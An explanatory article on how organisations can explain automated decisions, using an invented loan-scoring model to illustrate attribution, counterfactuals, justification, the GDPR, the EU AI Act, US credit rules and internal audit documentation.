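# How organisations can explain automated decisions: human oversight, records and model complexity

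## What does it mean to explain an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or influences by supplying a score, ranking or recommendation. Banks use such systems to assess loan applications, employers to filter CVs, and welfare agencies to work out who is eligible for a payment. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that most of these systems technically only make recommendations, but the resulting decisions are no less consequential.

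Research on explaining automated decisions is called explainable AI, or XAI. DARPA, the US military's research agency, introduced the term in 2016 with a call for systems that people could understand and trust. Most methods developed since describe how a model gets from its input to its output. A rejected loan applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want something else. They may be asking what happened, including which people, data and programs took part. They may be asking which facts about them lowered their score. Or they may want a justification, meaning the grounds that entitled the lender to refuse under the law and its own policy. An organisation may be able to answer one of these questions completely and the others not at all.

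### A loan refusal small enough to check

An invented lender scores everyone who applies for a loan. Each applicant starts with 80 points and loses some of them under three conditions:

- A: income is under 35,000 euros (minus 10).
- B: debts exceed 40% of income (minus 10).
- C: the applicant missed a payment in the last year (minus 5).

An applicant for whom B and C both hold loses a further 15. The lender approves scores of 60 or more and refuses the rest. In one formula, where each letter counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not:

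score = 80 − 10A − 10B − 5C − 15BC

The applicant in this example has A, B and C, so the score is 80 − 10 − 10 − 5 − 15 = 40, and the lender refuses the loan.

A model is the rule that turns facts about a person into a number, called the score. Each input the model uses, such as income, is a feature. The threshold here is 60. It is separate from the model, so the lender could raise it to 70 without changing the formula. An applicant with low income and heavy debts but no missed payment would then be refused instead of approved.

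The model is tiny so that a reader can check every later calculation by hand. It has three yes-or-no conditions, so there are only eight kinds of applicant.

| Conditions that hold | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | Approval |
| A | 70 | Approval |
| B | 70 | Approval |
| C | 75 | Approval |
| A and B | 60 | Approval |
| A and C | 65 | Approval |
| B and C | 50 | Refusal |
| A, B and C | 40 | Refusal |

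Low income lowers the score by ten points wherever it appears in the table, but it never turns an approval into a refusal. This lender refuses exactly the applicants with both heavy debts and a recent missed payment. So even here, the factors that lowered a score may differ from those that decided the outcome.

Some real credit models are fairly simple. The German credit agency SCHUFA now issues a score between 100 and 999, calculated by adding up points for twelve criteria. A record free of payment problems is worth 264 points. SCHUFA's older method used about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal's *Financial Services*. Other models are statistical. A program fits them to the records of past borrowers, and the output is an estimated probability of default, so a high number counts against the applicant.

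### What happened

The model calculates the score from three facts that people or other systems supply. Income may come from the application form, the debt figure from a credit agency, and the missed payment from another bank. A software firm may have built the model, and a risk committee may have set the threshold at 60. An employee may or may not have looked at the score of 40 before the letter went out. If the debt figure was wrong, the refusal would be wrong too, and rerunning the formula would give the same result.

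In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot (2026) describe AI-assisted decisions as chains of models, data sources, software services, business rules and human interventions, often with different organisations controlling different links. So the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs.

In this field, "provider" means the party that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and "deployer" means the party that uses it to decide about people. A bank that builds its own model is both. With SCHUFA, the roles are separate, since the agency makes the score and the bank uses it with other data to decide about the loan. SCHUFA's calculation therefore cannot explain a bank's refusal unless the bank also states what else it considered. It may also be unclear which calculation applies, because two lenders could be using different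 SCHUFA scores for the same person. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only about a quarter of the companies that used its older industry scores had moved to the new one, with about half expected by the end of 2026, and a bank can generally switch only after its supervisor approves.

An account of an automated decision can begin well before the decision itself. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, summarises an influential approach by Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh, who divide automated decision-making into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask what an organisation should record at each stage. On this view, an account of a refusal, for example, includes the choice to buy the scoring system as well as what happened on the day. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the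 ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is similarly broad. It asks organisations for "process-based" explanations, which demonstrate good governance across the design and use of a system, and "outcome-based" ones, which clarify a particular result. The ICO also treats the name of a team that can carry out a human review as part of an explanation, and this name could not come from analysing a model.

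### What moved the score

Of the 40 points the applicant lost, 10 were for income, 10 for debts, 5 for the missed payment and 15 for the combination of debts and the missed payment. The formula doesn't divide those 15 points between the two, so an attribution, which divides a score among the features, has to split them by some convention. A counterfactual explanation avoids this division by stating how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. For example, without the missed payment, this applicant would have scored 60 and got the loan.

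The literature calls both kinds of statement local because they concern a single decision. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all applicants, for instance by ranking features by their average influence. It can mislead anyone who applies it to one case. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of a model that puts half its weight on income in general, although credit history may have settled a particular application. The same problem arises with the invented lender's model. A missed payment alone loses an applicant 5 points, but this applicant lost 20 because they also had heavy debts.

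Anyone who has the formula can see all of this in it. The formula is therefore an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. SCHUFA claims that its new score is this simple, and that people can recalculate it from their own data without statistical expertise. A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, usually because it is too complex. A large neural network, for example, passes its input through many layers of nonlinear transformation. But even a simple formula like the lender's is a black box to the applicant if the lender keeps it secret.

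Engineers often explain complex models post hoc, using a separate method to examine the model's behaviour and explain its output afterwards. One common technique fits a simpler model to the black box's outputs for cases close to the one in question, then reports how the simpler model works. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, relay the standard criticism that such approximations can fail to capture the underlying model. An explanation is called faithful if it matches what the model did, and a readable explanation can still be unfaithful. Researchers disagree about how often accuracy requires a black box.

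Authors use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. Garouani and colleagues write that explainable AI covers why a system made a choice and interpretable AI covers how. Tajouri and colleagues use "explanation" for the how and "justification" for the why. Authors who seem to disagree may only be using the words differently, so it helps to check which convention each one follows.

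### Whether the decision was justified

If the lender hands over the formula, the inputs and the sum, the applicant can verify the 40 but may still object. They may ask why one missed payment should weigh four times as much on someone with debts, or why a late phone bill should count at all.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, reviews complaints that reached advice centres between March and May. People asked why moving home, switching to a cheaper electricity supplier or never having needed a credit card should lower their score. One wrote, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" The review draws on particularly striking cases and cannot show how common they are. Some complainants also had trouble getting a clear account of the calculation, despite SCHUFA's promises of transparency, but a clearer account would not have answered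 the question about the flat. SCHUFA might reply that people who have recently moved default more often, which, if true, is evidence that the criterion is predictive. The complainant is disputing whether it should count against a person who has always paid.

Tajouri and colleagues build their framework on the difference between explanation and justification. They use "explanation" for an account of what happened in the process that led to a decision, and "justification" for reasons to find the decision acceptable. In one of their imagined exchanges, which doesn't mention a model's weights or features, a lender refuses an applicant whose debts exceed 45% of income and cites its credit policy and the consumer credit rules behind it. The applicant answers that a new permanent job has raised their income. The lender replies that it must hold every applicant to the same standard.

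Górski compares explaining an automated decision to explaining a court ruling. People expect a judge to give the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not to disclose which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert cannot simply report that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on an external score should be held to the same standard.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because a justification that is not tied to the actual process may have been invented after the complaint arrived. Brandes draws on administrative law, which has long dealt with this problem. US courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and they distrust reasons offered later. If the lender tells the applicant that heavy debts and a missed payment made the loan too risky, that is a respectable justification, but only a record of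 what happened and what affected the score can establish that it was the lender's reason at the time. Górski is right that weights do not justify anything, but they are part of the evidence for whether a justification is honest.

Writers also disagree about what a justification should justify. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, apply the term to the use of a model as a whole, which is justified to everyone it may affect by showing that the model is reliable, fair and measures what it claims to measure. Experts and institutions have to provide that assurance, and an applicant is entitled to receive it without having to check the statistics. They use two other terms for what an individual needs. Recourse is information that helps someone get a better decision next time, and contestability is information good enough to support a demand that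 the organisation revoke the decision it has already made. Górski, like the lender in the imagined exchange, wants a justification in each case. Some of this disagreement is about labels. A lender should be able to answer both whether missed payments may count at all, which is a question about the model, and whether this applicant really missed one, which is a question about the case.

No deployer can plausibly claim that a decision needs no justification because a computer made it. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, describe three kinds of system. Some carry out rules that people had already written. Others learn to imitate past human decisions. The third kind derives its own rules from data in pursuit of a target that a person chose. In the loan example, somebody picked 35,000 euros, 40% and 60 points, and could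 have picked other numbers.

### Who is asking

Very different people may ask a lender to explain the same loan refusal. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) groups them, as is common, into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In the loan example, four kinds of questioner are enough to show how much their needs differ.

| Who asks | What they mostly want to know | What they can use |
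|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Was this right, and what would change it? | A plain statement that heavy debts and a missed payment together led to the refusal, where those facts came from, and whom to contact |
| The employee who reviews the case | Does the score fit this person's circumstances? | The inputs and their sources, the score of 40 against the threshold of 60, and the model's known weaknesses |
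| The auditor or regulator | Does the lender follow the rules across all its cases? | Documents on how the lender chose and tested the model, and records of many decisions |
| The engineer | Does the model work as intended? | The formula, the data behind it, and error rates for different groups |

An explanation that is useful to one person can be useless to another. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a note telling developers that a credit model makes too many errors on applicants under 30 with low but stable incomes. An engineer can act on that, but a 28-year-old applicant learns only that something may be wrong, not whether it affected their own application. Even a plain-language letter can be unhelpful. Tajouri and colleagues observe that "your income is below the required threshold" doesn't explain who set the threshold or why it is set at that level, and that it is more helpful to tell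 applicants how much their income would have to rise. Górski reports that lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of standard post-hoc methods, such as text with the influential passages marked.

The employee reviews the system's output, and the ICO also expects staff who work with that output to give the person affected a meaningful account of it. An employee who sees only "40, refuse" can't give that account and has little to review. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that auditors and regulators may demand rigorous documentation of compliance with legal, ethical and business standards, which an account of one applicant's points would do little to show.

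Who bears the burden of proof also differs. Huang and Grote observe that developers and deciding organisations have to show that a model is reliable, whereas a person who contests a single decision has to find the error in it. The applicant knows best whether the payment really was late, but won't know that a late payment is on file, or that it lowered the score by 20 points, unless the lender discloses it.

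## What does the law require an organisation to explain?

What an organisation must explain depends on the country, the kind of decision and, often, whether a person took part in it. No single law entitles people to an explanation of every automated decision. Three EU laws overlap: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in every sector, the Consumer Credit Directive covers loans, and the AI Act covers a list of sensitive uses of AI. Since the 1970s, US federal law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and a few states are now adding rules for automated decisions in general.

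### When a score counts as a decision

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation may not let a computer alone make a decision that has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must protect the person's interests, usually by letting them reach a human, state their view and contest the decision.

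The duty to explain is in Article 15(1)(h). Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them. The organisation normally has one month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to give similar information without being asked, around the time it obtains the data. No decision has been made at that stage, so the organisation can only describe the system in general terms.

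These duties clearly apply only where a computer decides alone, which used to leave a gap. A credit agency could say that it had only supplied a score and the bank had made the decision, while the bank could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but withheld the weights. The Court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, only the bank would have a duty to explain the score, and it could not do so because SCHUFA held the necessary information.

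The SCHUFA judgment also made it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee to the process. Lawyers already agreed that Article 22 still applied if the employee lacked the training or authority to depart from the computer's proposal. But according to Wendehorst and Dorffner's legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (2025), it was widely thought that Article 22 did not apply once someone examined the individual case. That view took no account of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Since the judgment, whether Article 22 applies depends on how far the score determines the outcome.

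If the invented lender had bought the applicant's score of 40 from an agency and refused everyone below 60, the agency's calculation would count as a decision and the agency would have to explain it. If the lender's staff regularly approved people with scores of 40 after reading their payslips, the agency could argue that the lender did not draw strongly on the score. The judgment does not set a percentage above which reliance counts as strong.

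### What the explanation has to contain

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more.

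An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had done its duty, although it had disclosed nothing further. CK went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over in practice. The expert listed the following:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score;
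- the mathematical formula;
- the value CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data earned the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after it calculated CK's. Without these scores for comparison, she could not check whether the explanation was true.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's standard depends more on whether the person can understand the explanation. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach a specific result, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used, and how. Handing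 over the algorithm does not meet this standard, because an algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough.

The judges also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. They did not make this approach compulsory.

The invented lender could give a good answer in a few sentences. It would say that it used the applicant's income, debts and payment history, and that debts above 40% of income count much more heavily when the applicant has also missed a payment in the last year. It would add that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment or with lower debts, but that a higher income alone would not have changed the outcome. Many applicants could not work this out from the lender's formula, even though the formula contains all of it.

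The words "actually applied" matter for complex models because they seem to rule out a post-hoc explanation that does not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. The GDPR has no exception for models that are hard to describe, so a company that cannot find out how its model uses a person's data will struggle to meet this standard.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion.

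### Loans since November 2026

The Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, gives consumers a more specific right. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person also took part in the decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effect on the decision. The consumer can also state their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

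If the invented lender operates in the EU, it therefore has to explain the refusal on request, even if an employee looked at the score of 40 and made the final choice. Whether or not the applicant asks, the lender must also inform them of the rejection without delay, disclose that the assessment used automated processing, and tell them about their right to a human assessment and how to contest the result.

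These rules have applied since 20 November 2026. They cover most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros but not mortgages. The rules come from a directive, so lenders have to follow the national laws that implement it, and the details may vary by country.

The directive also limits the reasons a lender can have for its decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that lenders must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use sensitive data, such as health data, or information from social networks, so a truthful explanation that mentions either would reveal a breach.

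### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act mainly regulates AI systems as products, but Article 86 gives rights to the people affected. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, it is the Act's only individual right in the strict sense, and the European Parliament added it late in the negotiations.

The right covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those whose uses the Act lists as subject to strict duties. Annex III lists the relevant uses, including hiring, school admissions, public benefits and credit scoring. Article 86 excludes one listed category, the safety components of critical infrastructure. A person can request an explanation if a deployer bases a decision on a listed system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

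Under *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. A bank that used an AI system's score would therefore have to say whether the score was binding or one of several considerations, and what else affected the decision. Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation.

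Article 86 can apply even when a person made the final decision. It is less clear how much the AI system must have contributed. The Act's preamble refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner prefer a broader reading that covers any use liable to influence the result substantially. They argue that Article 86 would otherwise add little to Article 22 of the GDPR after the SCHUFA judgment. Their argument is sensible, but the preamble is evidence against their reading.

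Two limits make Article 86 less important for loans. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive will often take its place. It also applies only to decisions that involve an AI system, and the Act's definition of an AI system excludes rules written only by people. If the invented lender's staff chose the points themselves, the Act would probably not apply to its formula, although the GDPR would.

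#### Has Article 86 started to apply?

In July 2026, the EU delayed the Act's rules on high-risk systems through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules will apply to the stand-alone uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The law firm Cooley (2026) attributes the delay mainly to technical standards that were not ready. The 2028 date does not affect the right to an explanation, because Article 86 covers only systems in Annex III.

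The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so on the wording of the Act that article has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps that date as the general starting date and defers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amending text on EUR-Lex changes nothing between Articles 77 and 95. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) also notes that the Omnibus does not change the dates of obligations it does not specifically address.

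Article 86 may still have little effect before December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among the postponed provisions. Article 111(2) is a greater obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, so a bank could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 for a scoring system it already uses.

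Cooley reads this exemption as covering a type and model of system, so new copies of an unchanged system could remain exempt even if a provider supplies them after December 2027. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private organisation that rejects an Article 86 request today has a reasonable but uncertain legal argument. It would be unwise to rely on that argument where the GDPR requires an explanation anyway.

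The person also has to find out that a high-risk system played a part in the decision. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people this, but because it is in Chapter III, it does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. As a partial remedy, Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that an organisation should have to give some account of how it reached a decision if there are objective signs that it used such a system, for example because most companies in the sector do.

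### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person, a simple formula or a neural network made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally requires the lender to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. A lender cannot write only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, because that is not a specific reason.

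The regulation's official commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to select the reasons. One compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. At the invented lender, those people scored 60 or 65 and all have low incomes too, so the lender would leave out income and name the heavy debts and the missed payment. The other method compares the applicant with everyone who applied. Many of those people earn more than 35,000 euros, so the lender might list income as well. Two lenders with the same formula could therefore lawfully give the same applicant different reasons.

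Lenders must accurately describe the factors they actually considered, but they need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so an explanation as short as "Length of residence" can be enough. The EU's standard is more demanding here, since the organisation must make clear how it used the data.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a circular that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau said that lenders using its sample form for refusals could not tick the nearest item if the real reason was something else. A vague phrase such as "purchasing history" would probably not suffice for a decision based on someone's spending.

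The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders lost a clear statement of how the agency interpreted the law, but the Act and Regulation B still require them to give specific reasons. Neither contains an exception for models that the lender does not understand.

### State laws and the United Kingdom

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) extends well beyond credit, applying to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services. It covers technology that materially influences a decision, including through a score or ranking, so involving a person does not remove the duty to explain.

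Before using such technology, a deployer must notify the person, which it can do through a prominent public notice. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the part the technology played. It must also explain the person's rights to correct their data and request human review, and give them a simple way to obtain further information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

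The statute does not expressly require the deployer to state which factors led to the refusal. Colorado's 2024 act, which this one replaces, required the deployer to give the principal reasons. A letter stating that "an automated score contributed to our decision" might satisfy the new text. The state attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements by 1 January 2027, and the rules may include standards for describing the technology's role. Those rules will largely determine how informative the letters are.

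A deployer in Colorado may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it has done so. Unlike in the EU, no authority has to weigh the secret against the person's interests first. Lenders that send a federal credit notice need not send another if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements. Insurers and many health-care organisations have separate rules or exemptions. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and the law gives individuals no new right to sue.

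California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions that also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to businesses covered by the state's privacy act that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing and employment. These businesses must notify people beforehand. On request, they must explain the logic of the system and how they used its output to reach a decision about the person. Many loan decisions will fall outside these rules, because the privacy act exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers.

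The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with new provisions that came into force in February 2026. Organisations can now let a computer make significant decisions alone in more situations, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. People can still request meaningful information about the logic behind a decision. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments do not bind UK courts, but judges may take them into account.

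The main duties, as of December 2026, are these:

| Law | Who must explain | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, including a score provider if others draw strongly on its score | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Anyone subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects | Normally within one month of a request |
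| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The assessment, including the logic, risks and effect of automated processing | Consumers whose credit assessment involved such processing | On request, since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | People significantly affected by a decision based on a system in Annex III | On request; formally since 2 August 2026, but doubtful in practice before 2 December 2027 |
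| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender | The specific principal reasons for refusal | Refused credit applicants | Notice normally within 30 days of a completed application |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The deployer | The decision and the technology's role, in plain language | People with an adverse outcome that the technology materially influenced | Within 30 days of the decision, from 1 January 2027 |
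| California's privacy rules | The business using the system | The logic and how the output was used | People subject to a significant decision with little or no human involvement | On request, from 1 January 2027 |
| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | The organisation responsible for the decision | Information about the decision and, on request, its logic | People subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Normally within one month of a request for the logic |

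## What must be approved and documented while a system is built?

When an applicant asks why the lender refused a loan, much of the answer depends on decisions people made months or years earlier, while building the model. They chose what it should predict, which records it should learn from and what score an applicant needed for approval. The finished model doesn't contain the reasons for those choices, so if nobody wrote the reasons down, the lender has to reconstruct them after a complaint.

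The law rarely names the person who must approve each choice, so organisations mostly decide this for themselves. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that human oversight requires explicitly assigned roles and often several groups of people. Besides those who check single outputs, they want developers to watch how a system performs over many cases, and compliance officers to enforce rules and contracts. The invented lender could divide the work like this:

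| Stage | A choice that later explanations depend on | Who approves it | What they write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use the model for personal loans only | Head of lending | Permitted and forbidden uses |
| Outcome to predict | Count a loan as failed if a payment is 90 days late | Head of lending and head of risk | The definition, and the alternatives they rejected |
| Data and labels | Learn from loans made between 2018 and 2023 | Data protection officer and head of risk | Sources, gaps, and how staff labelled doubtful cases |
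| Features | Use income, debts and missed payments, but not postcode | Compliance officer | The definition, source and reason for each feature |
| Model | Deduct 15 extra points for heavy debts with a missed payment | Validator who did not build the model | Simpler versions tried, and their results |
| Threshold | Approve scores of 60 or more | Credit committee | Assumed costs, expected refusals, date of next review |
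| Testing | Set the highest acceptable error rate for each group | Validator | Limits set before the test, results, exceptions |
| Release | Go live despite known weaknesses | Named senior manager | Version, unresolved problems, signature |
| Updates | Decide whether a change needs new tests | Model owner and validator | What changed, when and why |
| Retirement | Decide when to stop and what to keep | Model owner | Last day of use, location of old versions |

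The choice of outcome to predict affects what every later explanation means. Under the definition in the table, a borrower who paid 90 days late but repaid everything counts as a failure. Another lender might count only loans that lost money. Both lenders could tell an applicant that similar people "often default" but mean different things by it.

The data can have gaps that can't be seen in the model. A lender can only know whether people repaid if it lent to them. If its staff had always refused people with heavy debts and a missed payment, the records would contain no evidence of whether that group repays, and the 15-point deduction would rest on someone's judgement. The gap would remain after release because this lender refuses everyone in the group, so it won't learn whether they would have repaid unless it approves a few of them as a test.

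Features need definitions as well as names, because "missed payment" might include a disputed phone bill or a direct debit that failed for one day. Some SCHUFA complainants asked why moving home should count against them. A lender can only give the real reason for using a feature like that if somebody recorded it when approving the feature.

### Why 60 points?

The invented lender's model only produces scores, so analysing it cannot show that 60 is the right threshold. To choose a threshold, the lender also needs to know how often loans fail at each score and what a failure costs, and to decide how much wrongful refusals matter.

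Suppose the lender earns 500 euros on each loan that the borrower repays, and has records from when it still lent to people with 50 points. The table shows the average profit or loss per loan under two assumptions about the cost of a failed loan.

| Score | Loans that fail | Average result if a failure costs 4,500 euros | Average result if a failure costs 9,500 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4% | +300 | +100 |
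| 65 | 6% | +200 | −100 |
| 60 | 8% | +100 | −300 |
| 50 | 15% | −250 | −1,000 |

For example, with a score of 60 and a cost of 4,500 euros, the calculation is 0.92 × 500 − 0.08 × 4,500 = 100. Using the same model and scores in both cases, a lender that wants to avoid losses at any score would set the threshold at 60 in the first case and 70 in the second.

Even this calculation leaves out the applicants' interests. At 50 points, 85 of every 100 people would have repaid, but the lender refuses them all. A public lender might accept a small loss to reach those people. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that nobody can choose which kind of error to avoid without stating the values of the organisation or team. An attribution can account for all 40 points the applicant lost without showing how the lender made that choice. The evidence for the threshold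 would be the committee's minutes, with the cost figures it relied on and the number of wrongful refusals it would accept.

### What each document can answer

A datasheet records who collected a dataset, how, for what purpose and whom it covers. The idea comes from the electronics industry, where manufacturers supply a sheet with each component. Raji and colleagues give the example of a smile detector for photo booths. The datasheet for its training photographs shows that about 78% of the people in them were 45 or younger, so an auditor would know to test the detector on older faces. A datasheet for the lender's records could show that they leave out everyone the lender had refused. It could not show how the model uses the data, or whether this applicant's debt figure is correct.

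A model card is a short description of a trained model's intended use, the assumptions behind it and its performance for different groups of people. An employee reviewing the loan refusal could learn from it that the model makes more mistakes about people with irregular incomes. That is a reason to look at the payslips, but it doesn't establish that the model made a mistake this time.

AI laboratories publish system cards with their major models. These are longer reports, mainly on each model's abilities, risks and safeguards. If the lender used a language model to read payslips, the system card might warn that the model sometimes invents figures. The card can't include the lender's instructions to the model or the lender's threshold, because the laboratory doesn't know them.

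Organisations carry out an impact assessment before using a system, to identify whom it might harm and how. The AI Act requires one from public bodies, private providers of public services and deployers of credit-scoring systems, among others. According to a 2024 summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, these deployers must describe how they intend to use the system, whom it will affect, the specific risks, the human oversight and what they will do if those risks occur. The assessment may show which people the lender expected to refuse wrongly, but it can't show what happened to a particular applicant because it is a forecast.

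A change log lists each version of a system with its dates and changes. If the lender raised its threshold from 55 to 60 on 1 March, the log shows which threshold applied to a refusal on 3 March. It also shows why the lender made the change if the entry gives the reason and not just "threshold updated".

### An internal audit, stage by stage

These documents are often spread across different teams, and some may not exist. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a five-stage internal audit that collects and tests them before a product's launch. They borrowed from aviation, finance and especially medical devices, whose makers must keep a "design history file" of every design decision, review and change.

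1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for and which principles it should meet. The product team supplies its requirements, and the auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They hardly touch the system itself.
2. **Mapping.** The auditors record who contributed to the system and how its parts fit together. They interview the engineers, because a series of individually sensible choices can combine badly. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists what could go wrong so that the team can test the most important risks first.
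3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors use a checklist to find the documents that should already exist, including datasheets and model cards. If something is missing, they can make the product team write it or write it themselves.
4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, using inputs based on the risks they have listed. They then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree a plan for repairs with the engineers. They put everything in a design history file and summarise it in a report. Management can then release the system, delay it or abandon it.

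At the hypothetical lender, mapping might show that the engineers assumed someone would check each missed payment, while the lending staff assumed the credit agency had already done so. Testing the formula would not have exposed this, because the formula calculates correctly even when the data is wrong.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented clients. A photo booth company can go ahead after adding more varied faces to the training data and letting customers opt in. Work on a child abuse screening tool may have to stop altogether, since a missed case could lead to a child's death and a false alarm could separate a family. These examples show how the audit would work but are not evidence that it prevents harm.

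The method's main weakness is that the auditors work for the company they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an audit can become reputation management. External auditors are more independent, but they often see only the system's outputs, because companies protect training data and earlier versions as trade secrets. Internal and external audits are therefore more useful together, with internal auditors producing records that outsiders can check.

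### What providers must write down

The AI Act makes much of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, and the duty will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 11*, a provider must prepare technical documentation before it puts a system on the market or into service, and keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

The minimum contents are in *Annex IV*, also on the European Commission's website. They include:

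- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them;
- what the system is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of its different parameters;
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it;
- the accuracy expected overall and for specific groups;
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
- relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

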